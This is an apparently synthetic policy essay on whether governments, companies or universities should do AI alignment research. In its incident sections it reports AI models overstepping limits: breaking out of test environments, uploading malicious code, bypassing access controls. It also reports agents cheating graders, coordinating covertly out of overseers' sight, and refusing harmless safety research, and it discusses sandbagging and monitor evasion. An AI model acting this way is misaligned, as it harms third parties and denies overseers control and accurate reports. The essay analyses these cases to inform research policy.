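# Publicly funded national AI laboratories as producers of alignment research

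## Public AI laboratories and what counts as alignment research

A public AI laboratory is an AI research body that a state owns or mainly funds. Some are government institutes only a few years old. Others are older national laboratories that began in weapons physics, or research centres outside government but funded largely by it. Since November 2023, about a dozen governments have set up or designated bodies to study the safety of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Part of this work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Universities also do alignment research, as do frontier companies (those that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). People in the field disagree about how to divide the work, partly because they define alignment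 research differently.

### What a misaligned model does

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists escapes from test environments among the incidents that have damaged public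 trust in AI.

The testers wanted to see skill at hacking. The fault was that they meant the models to attack simulated machines, but the models carried out a different task. Alignment researchers would want to know why the models explained away the evidence, how a developer could train out that habit, and how an overseer could catch it in time.

The AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the UK institute") is the British government's research body on advanced AI. Its guide for grant applicants, *Our priority research areas*, divides the field into two questions. The first is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The second is how to prevent such actions even when a system may attempt them, for instance by monitoring it or limiting what it can reach. Researchers usually call the second kind of work control. There is good reason to count control as alignment research, since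 a monitor that catches a model departing from its instructions has detected misalignment. A strict reader might still exclude it because it assumes misalignment and tries to contain it.

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team described its method in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*. The team starts with a promising technique and sketches a safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sketching one shows which steps of the argument nobody can yet support. The team then tries to restate those gaps as well-defined problems in existing academic fields, so that specialists with no experience in AI safety can work on them.

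### Capability tests, safeguards and standards

The tests that went wrong at Anthropic had a different purpose from alignment research. They were evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and were meant to measure how well the models could attack a network, a dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reports on its home page that two recent open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A minister can use these figures to judge how soon a given hacking skill will be freely available, but they don't show whether any of the models does what its developer intends.

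Safeguards are the measures a company adds to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. To test them, researchers play the part of a malicious user and try to get the help anyway. The adversary is a person, whereas alignment researchers worry about the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute divides its staff along this line, and in a post on its technical work it assigns misuse to a Safeguards Analysis team and loss of control to its Control and Alignment teams. The two problems overlap somewhat. If a criminal talks a model into helping with a poison, the model has followed its user's wishes and defied its developer's, and a training method that fixed one problem might help with the other.

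Standards work means writing down how others should test or build AI systems. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), sought public comment on draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), promised the UK institute a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Standards can spread methods that already work, but alignment may have few such methods yet, since the AI Security Institute team believes that no known technical mitigation is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

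### Why the distinction matters

Testing produces results that are easy to count. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. This is a substantial testing record, but it does not show whether public money has made any model more reliable, because researchers can find a fault without knowing how to build a model that lacks it.

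Official language makes capability testing and alignment research hard to tell apart. Australia’s AI Safety Institute's *About us* page defines "AI safety science" as the study of how to measure, understand and shape the behaviour of AI systems, which covers both. In July 2026 the Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton warned of models "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", which describes misalignment. Yet *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that the institute Charlton presented as part of the response was "a national testing capability".

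People also use arguments for one kind of work to justify the other. When the UK government founded its institute, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run evaluations touching national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. This is a strong reason for a state to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. It is a much weaker reason for a state to study whether models deceive their overseers, since a mathematician could study parts of that question without a security clearance or access to a frontier model.

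A testing body can still contribute to alignment. Capability tests revealed the Claude incidents. The US testing centre's website has a research post titled "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", and cheating on a test of skill is evidence of how a model tends to behave. Some evaluations test alignment directly. The AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* agenda calls for tests of behaviour that people cannot efficiently oversee, and for tests against models that might actively try to deceive their examiners. Classifying work by the question it answers is therefore safer than classifying it by the name of the team that did it.

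### Kinds of public body

Britain's AI Security Institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the prime minister broke up that department in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). On the institute's *About* page, its leaders say they designed it "like a startup in the government". Staff test models before release by agreement with the companies, do in-house research and fund research by outsiders. Being inside a ministry gives an institute close access to ministers, but it also means the institute can be moved when they reorganise departments.

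The United States put its testing body inside NIST, a standards agency. The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or "the US centre"). *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that "super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, assesses foreign systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its listed tasks do not include alignment. The closest is the search for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour, which covers only adversaries'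 systems.

National laboratories are much older and larger. The US Department of Energy has 17, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and most are government-owned sites run by contractors. They have supercomputers and staff with security clearances, and AI is one of their many programmes. MITRE, a non-profit company, operates federally funded research and development centres, a related kind of body that works for government agencies under long-term contracts and does not compete commercially. Both kinds of institution can do classified work that a university would find hard to host. Neither exists specifically for AI safety, so alignment research competes with the sponsoring agency's other priorities.

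A state-backed research institute is further removed from government. Mila, in Montréal, grew out of university research groups and receives federal money under Canada's national AI strategy. It still has close ties to the state. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the Government of Canada's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which helps set the research priorities of the Canadian AI Safety Institute ("the Canadian institute"). Unlike Mila, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government backs, trains its own large general models. Its researchers can therefore study a model's training directly without asking a company's permission, which few public bodies can do.

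Funding agencies do little research themselves. At the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), programme managers choose a problem and pay universities and companies to work on it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows a similar model. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's main grant scheme for outside researchers, which has offered grants of up to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project* page. The institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* lists the Canadian institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders as other backers. An institute can therefore be both a laboratory and a funder, and the money behind "public" alignment research is partly private.

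### From Bletchley Park to an international network

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. According to the founding paper, companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations and support research. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Japan and Singapore followed in 2024, and on 12 November of that year the Canadian government announced in Montréal an institute under its innovation ministry. Brooks (2024) reported the announcement for CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that runs part of the institute's programme. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with similar bodies, many of which had British help.

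The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. The AI Security Institute lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia joined before it had an institute. China and India have comparable bodies outside the network. China's, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing institutions that includes Shanghai AI Laboratory.

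After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss the science of AI evaluation, the AI Security Institute (2026) reports. The network is therefore mainly a place to agree on methods of measurement. International money for alignment research has gone through the Alignment Project instead. For instance, Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects joined it in February 2026, with up to $165,000 a year each.

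### Ten bodies compared

The French, Japanese, South Korean, Singaporean and Chinese rows describe each body's arrangements at its founding or in its first years.

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Legal powers over companies | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | None; voluntary cooperation | In-house and funded |
| US: CAISSI | November 2023 | NIST (Department of Commerce) | None; voluntary agreements | Neither as a stated task; tests capabilities and security |
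| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Funded, through CIFAR; the National Research Council leads separate government-directed safety projects |
| EU: European AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Yes: under the AI Act the Commission can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers | Neither as a main task; evaluation and enforcement |
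| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Secretariat for defence and national security, with the economy ministry | None | Mainly evaluation; member bodies such as Inria do their own research |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Neither as a main task; testing guides and standards |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None of its own | Some in-house safety research, mostly on evaluation |
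| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None | In-house, alongside testing |
| China: Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2020 | Backed by the Shanghai city government | None | In-house |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025, set up in 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None; supports regulators | Some in-house safety research; mainly testing |

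Hardly any public body both does alignment research and has legal power over AI companies. The European AI Office belongs to an institution that can compel companies to give access to their models, but the office mainly enforces the law. The UK institute does alignment research and funds more, but it needs companies' consent to see their unreleased models. That could change under a clause that British ministers tabled for a cybersecurity bill in October 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. In mid-November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

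## The case for governments doing alignment research themselves

A government can get more alignment research without hiring researchers itself, by giving grants to universities or requiring companies to do the work. People who think the state should employ its own alignment researchers usually start from one of four arguments: companies will pay for too little of this research, companies are poor judges of their own models, ministers need advisers who know the subject first-hand, or the state has secrets and convening power that nobody else has. Some advocates go further and want a large public laboratory that trains its own frontier models.

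### A public good that companies underprovide

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. A published method for catching deceptive models fits this description well. Rivals can copy it, and it protects many people who were never customers of the company that developed it.

Suppose a research project costs £10 million and is worth £100 million to society, but the firm that pays for it would get only £5 million of that. The firm would lose £5 million, so it declines, and society misses out on a net gain of £90 million. Now suppose three rival firms would each gain £5 million from the project, whoever paid. If they split the bill, each would end up about £1.7 million better off. But a firm that lets the other two pay keeps the full £5 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

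*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes this coordination problem among developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, which is the usual argument for public research grants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to pay for research that would reduce harms when those harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

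Companies do spend money on alignment, though, partly because it sells. Few customers will keep paying for a coding agent that ignores instructions. If the firm's return in the example were £12 million, it would fund the project itself, and government funding would add no new research. Advocates reply that companies spend money on the problems customers notice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that markets reward safe products, but that firms can be expected to underinvest where the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as pedestrians hit by a self-driving car. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a similar case, in which a firm's AI agent diverts some of the firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task. The firm loses useful work, so it has some reason to prevent this, but if the agent also harms other firms,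 investors may not bear the full cost.

This reply seems right, but it mainly supports public money for research on failures that are rare, delayed or borne by outsiders, and gives little support to public money for alignment research in general. An official may struggle to tell which research qualifies, since a firm knows its own expected return better than the official does.

The larger difficulty is that the argument supports public money but not necessarily public employees. In the example, a £10 million grant to a university would produce the same £90 million net gain. A subsidy to the firm of slightly over £5 million would too, at about half the cost to the taxpayer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a scheme called quadratic finance, in which developers choose projects to support and the government tops up those with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project's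 total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If ten developers each gave £100,000, the project would receive £10 million, including £9 million from the government, whereas £1 million from a single developer would attract no top-up.

*Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research on AI reliability and security, suggests that the US Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation directly fund the most promising areas. It argues that government is uniquely placed to put large sums into areas that respondents rated important but hard to make progress on. The UK AI Security Institute says its own grant scheme, the Alignment Project, has grown to more than £27 million. To justify a government laboratory, advocates also need to explain why a grant could not buy the same work.

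### Companies as judges of their own models

A developer decides whether its own model is safe to release, and it loses sales if it decides the model is not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies delaying a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concludes that policymakers should not rely on self-regulation, because developers' incentives do not fully match the public interest.

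Anthropic, for example, investigated break-ins by its own models and found misalignment. That finding was unflattering, which is some reason to believe its other finding, that the models had not tried to hide what they did. But the second finding would be more credible if an investigator with no commercial interest had reached it independently. The UK's AI Security Institute presents this independence as a reason to work there. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement for its red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), offers "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure".

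A company's conflict of interest matters much more when it evaluates its own work than when it develops new methods. If a company finds a training method that makes models more honest, the method is no worse for having come from a company, provided that others can check it. Taken alone, then, the argument supports having an independent examiner, which might be a university or a non-profit auditor. States also have conflicts of interest.

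But a government may be unable to test models reliably with existing methods. A model might deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes three ways this could happen: a model might recognise that it is being tested, wait to misbehave until a date after pre-release testing would have ended, or misbehave so rarely that a small sample misses it. A low score on a hacking test would then be weak evidence that the model can't hack. The institute is therefore studying ways to detect sandbagging, including probes that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Because independent testing needs this research, the case for testing is also a case for alignment research, though it supports research on detecting misalignment more strongly than research on training it away.

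### Experts who can question the companies

According to its research agenda, the UK institute exists to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The agenda lists three ways to have an effect: "state awareness", which means giving findings to decision-makers in the British and American governments and to national security bodies; turning findings into standards; and acting as an independent technical partner to AI companies.

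A company might assure a minister that its monitoring system would catch a model trying to copy itself to an outside server. Someone on the minister's side has to know to ask whether the company tested the monitor against a model that was actively trying to evade it, whether the monitor depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and what happens if the model stops writing that reasoning down. People who have built such monitors and found ways to evade them will probably ask better questions than people who have only read about them.

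The AI Security Institute gives a separate reason for moving from measuring risks to finding technical solutions in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It says the gap between what models can do and what anyone can do to make them safe "is growing fast". It believes that control methods stop scaling reliably at some level of capability, because human auditors can no longer keep up. Systems beyond that level would have to be aligned. An institute that only measured risks could tell ministers that the gap was widening but could do little to close it.

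This is a good reason for somebody to do the research, but not necessarily the state. The institute says in its agenda that it favours solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". That is the right test, but parts of its own alignment programme do not clearly meet it, because the programme draws on complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and universities have plenty of experts in these fields.

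A sceptic could also say that understanding research takes far fewer people than producing it. The best answer is that if good researchers will only come to a place where they can do research, the government has to let them do some original work to have them available to advise. The institute offers most new staff between £65,000 and £145,000. Frontier companies can pay far more, so the institute advertises research freedom, access to models before release and chances to publish. The recruitment argument is plausible, although a job advertisement only shows what the employer thinks will attract people, and the argument would justify only a fairly small programme.

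### Secrets and rival companies

The UK institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community, who can tell it what attacks real adversaries are attempting. This knowledge is somewhat relevant to alignment as well as to capability tests. The institute's control researchers want to apply what traditional security has learned about untrustworthy people to untrustworthy AI agents. They also plan to test whether a model could break into a developer's systems and steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Intelligence agencies know a good deal about both subjects. The drawback is some secrecy, and the institute says in its agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives.

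A government can also bring competitors together. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In the example of the three firms, an outsider could solve the problem by persuading each to pay a third of the cost. A company may also show a government team a weakness that it would hide from a rival. The institute's red team says it shares its findings on safeguards with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

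Even so, convening depends more on standing and money than on having a laboratory. Staff who do research can help choose the right problems and spot weak proposals, but a funding agency with good advisers could do much of that.

### A "CERN for AI"

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who wanted a collaboration on that scale to share its results globally. The phrase now covers quite different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a laboratory that trains frontier models, one that applies AI to public goods such as medical research, and one devoted to understanding and controlling AI systems. *International Institutions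 for Advanced AI* (2023) had already outlined a laboratory of the last kind, which would have a lot of computing power and many engineers but would get its models through agreements with leading developers.

European advocates mostly want to train models. The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, whose *CERN for AI* argues that the EU "cannot gamble on foreign, profit-driven companies" to make AI trustworthy. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The proposed institution would study reliability and interpretability (how a model works internally), then build the promising approaches into cutting-edge systems. Member countries would have ultimate control, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join EU states as founders. The Centre's *Why the Commission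 must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take some 200,000 of Nvidia's top chips, about ten times the scale of the EU's existing computing programme. Outside Europe, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that "we want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Since then the Commission has mostly offered computing infrastructure. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. Brussels is putting in €5 billion and hopes to mobilise more than €30 billion in all, according to Loupia (2026), *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards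 d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*. Hoos and Irgens, board members of CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, object in *The European Commission is playing with words* that none of this resembles CERN, which rests on a treaty, takes only public money and concentrates its people on one site.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest thing to a public frontier laboratory. It appears to have grown out of a Franco-German plan of November 2025. In *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected a launch in late March 2026, but EFAI launched on 2 December. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names seven founding states: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They will combine public computing power with private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens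 lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts initial funding at over €1 billion, roughly a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted, and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027. According to Paperjam's *IA*, the states have not yet decided what each will contribute.

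It is not clear how much alignment research EFAI will do. The original announcement promised models that were more reliable and "more aligned with our values". But in February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the early priorities were agents, reinforcement learning, physical AI and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave). Most work on those topics makes models more capable.

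### Whether a public laboratory would speed up the race

A national laboratory that trains frontier models adds another competitor, and its discoveries may help other developers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that even a collaboration confined to safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses and weaken companies' incentive to do their own safety research. It suggests strict limits on membership, strong information security, and joint appointments for the companies' safety researchers.

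Proponents of a frontier laboratory can reply that it might reduce the number of developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that safety and security may be easier to ensure if one international institution does a large share of frontier development, since each extra developer could add risks. This argument holds only if the public laboratory replaces other developers. EFAI would not replace any American or Chinese company, so by the same reasoning it could slightly increase the risks.

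The other reply is that a public laboratory would behave differently. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* argues that a public-private non-profit can escape the pressure to "release or perish" and take on riskier, slower research. This is reasonable for commercial pressure, but governments also press for speed. At the Paris summit where EFAI was launched, French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The Centre for Future Generations itself says urgent action is the only way to avoid missing the opportunity.

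A safety laboratory that used the companies' models instead of building its own would not add another competitor in AI development. But it would need the companies' consent to see anything unreleased, as the UK institute does now.

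## The cases for companies, for universities, and for a government that only tests

Some people would leave alignment research to the companies that train the models, and others would have the state pay universities to do it. The US centre's mandate fits the narrower idea that a government should measure dangers and help write standards while others develop the methods.

### The case for companies

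Alignment methods mostly act on a model while a company is training it. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer puts it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader misses cheating, the model can learn to cheat. A researcher studying why a model cheats therefore wants the tasks, the grades and copies of the model from several points in training. Companies have all of these, but outsiders usually see only the finished model.

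Anthropic used such records to investigate its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Its September assessment describes how the company took a copy of Claude Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it further on a wider set of alignment tasks. Some tasks of this kind are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. The company then scored the models for biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target is real, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The median score was 6 for the half-trained copy, 4 for the finished Mythos 5, and 2 for the copy trained on the extra alignment tasks. Another AI model assigned the scores and there were few test scenarios, but this is fairly good evidence that the extra training helped. The experiment required the half-trained model and the company's own training tasks.

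Anthropic also searched its training records for the behavior behind the worst break-in. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. These episodes clustered in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, and some of those tasks had design faults that made the intended solution impossible. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the faulty tasks, but it never found a single root cause for the behavior.

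OpenAI's largest incident involved a model that no outside examiner would normally have seen. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into its own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately used an internal software store as a message board to share discoveries and ways to reach the internet. Investigators reviewed the agents' written reasoning from an earlier training run that had contributed to the model. They found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during the run, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

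The investigators also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved. Such tasks made up only 22% of the test the agents were taking (198 of 898). The agents seem to have misbehaved most when they could not succeed honestly. This fits Anthropic's evidence on impossible tasks and gives developers something specific to change in training.

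By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader did not consistently mark this as wrong. Later models could learn the behaviour from a grading fault like that, and an outsider who tested only the finished model would see the behaviour but not its cause.

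Companies also have records of ordinary use. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points where the user's mood soured, and to assess whether the model had done something misaligned. Academics can use public collections such as WildChat, a set of conversations that users agreed to share, but those conversations are getting old and people probably held back the sensitive ones. OpenAI tested how well WildChat represents private traffic by having five recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and grading the replies for 19 kinds of fault. It compared the results against recent private conversations, which universities do not have.

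Outside researchers depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had an AI agent search public documents for incidents of agents misbehaving, and believes most of those it found occurred in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 24 that had enough detail to include. Anthropic had published 21 of them in system cards (the reports that accompany a new model), and OpenAI the other three in a blog post.

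### Why the companies' records are not enough

The companies with this information also have products to sell. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early alignment tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A researcher with no product to ship might have made the same choice on the same evidence, but would have had less reason to discount the slightly worse test results.

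The right people at a company may not read the records it has. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security incident in early July did not know that the board existed. After they rebuilt the software store, the agents set up another board. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June, but Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's statement on a separate incident, in which its agents took over a wiki site, did not say what the company had known or when.

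Anthropic's own account changed too. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept saying that they were in a simulation. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed an incident. Staff found the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found nothing else as serious. This last search was impressive, but the prospect of an outside review had helped prompt it.

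A defender of company research can reply that outsiders can check a company without replacing it. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, investigated the OpenAI incident independently and published their report on the same day as the company's. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Both companies agreed to this voluntarily, so a company with more to hide could refuse.

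Government testers have found problems as well. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet while the institute was testing it. The institute had earlier found that Claude models sometimes refused to help with harmless AI safety research. Only Anthropic could retrain the models, and the institute's job advertisement *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* says the company then tested for this problem and fixed it in its next model.

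### Money, staff and computing power

Britain spends far more on its institute than the United States spends on its centre. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year. Congress allocated $10 million to the US centre for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, according to ARI (2026), an American policy group that was asking Congress to prioritise NIST's funding. At the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million), the American sum is about £7.5 million, roughly a ninth of the British one.

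The UK institute is also growing. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's 2025 spending plans included £240 million for it, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. Ministers also cite an extra £500 million in the October Budget. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says this money is for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If the institute's £120 million comes out of the £500 million, about three-quarters of it goes elsewhere.

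| Body | Resource | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Yearly funding | £66 million | The whole institute | AI Security Institute |
| UK institute | Extra funding, October 2026 | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| UK institute | Technical staff | More than 100 | All technical work, including capability testing | AI Security Institute |
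| UK institute | Pay | £65,000 to £145,000, plus pension | Most offers for alignment red team posts, March 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| UK institute | Computing power | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing | National machines that other researchers also use | AI Security Institute |
| US centre | Federal funding, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million (about £7.5 million) | Research, standards and testing | Federal Budget IQ |
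| OpenAI and Anthropic | Free use of their models | Up to £200 million in credits | A new British biosecurity laboratory | HM Treasury |
| Anthropic | Internal records | About 481 million transcripts | One search for signs of internet access | Anthropic |

Two of the companies have offered a single British laboratory in a different field free model credits worth more than the UK institute's extra funding, which gives some idea of the companies' scale. The credits cost the companies less to provide than their face value, but the gift is still large compared with a public budget.

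The British government has stretched its usual pay rules for the institute. At the top of the scale, the institute adds a technical allowance of £76,230 to a base salary of £68,770. It also contributes 28.97% of the base salary, nearly £20,000, to the employee's pension.

The £1.5 billion for computing is harder to interpret because it is the value of national machines that the institute shares with other users, though it has priority. Its access may well be enough to train small models and run large open ones. A bigger budget would not by itself let the institute repeat Anthropic's experiment on Mythos 5, because that also requires a partly trained copy of Claude.

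### The case for universities

A professor with tenure can spend ten years on a proof that may not work, or publish a result that embarrasses a company, without losing the job. Company researchers are more likely to work on the next model, and government researchers on the minister's current concerns. If aligning very capable systems needs new ideas, it makes sense to fund some researchers who don't have to show results this year. Academics also usually publish their methods, so students can learn them and rivals can find mistakes in them.

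Universities also have experts on questions that AI companies are only starting to worry about. When Anthropic's researchers investigated the break-ins, they had to ask what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning, and they sometimes disagreed about the answers. Philosophers have long worked on the first question, and psychologists know a lot about how people reason towards the conclusion they want. Their ideas may not carry over to language models, but a company is unlikely to employ enough of these specialists to find out.

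Supporters of the university model think the state should pay for the research and let academics choose much of it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, says it has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, its largest single investment area. That averages £400 million a year, about six times the UK institute's yearly funding. The money covers AI of every kind, including explainable AI, computing on small local devices and environmentally sustainable systems. If 5% of it went to alignment research at universities, they would get £20 million a year.

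Individual grants are much smaller. The UK government offered up to £200,000 a project through the Challenge Fund, the UK institute's £5 million programme for AI security research. This is enough for some training experiments. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on texts with varying amounts of discussion about AI behaving well or badly. They found that discussion of AI in the training text contributed to misalignment. The experiment required control over all the training text, but not a frontier model.

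A rough calculation shows what such work costs. Suppose a model of that size trains on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

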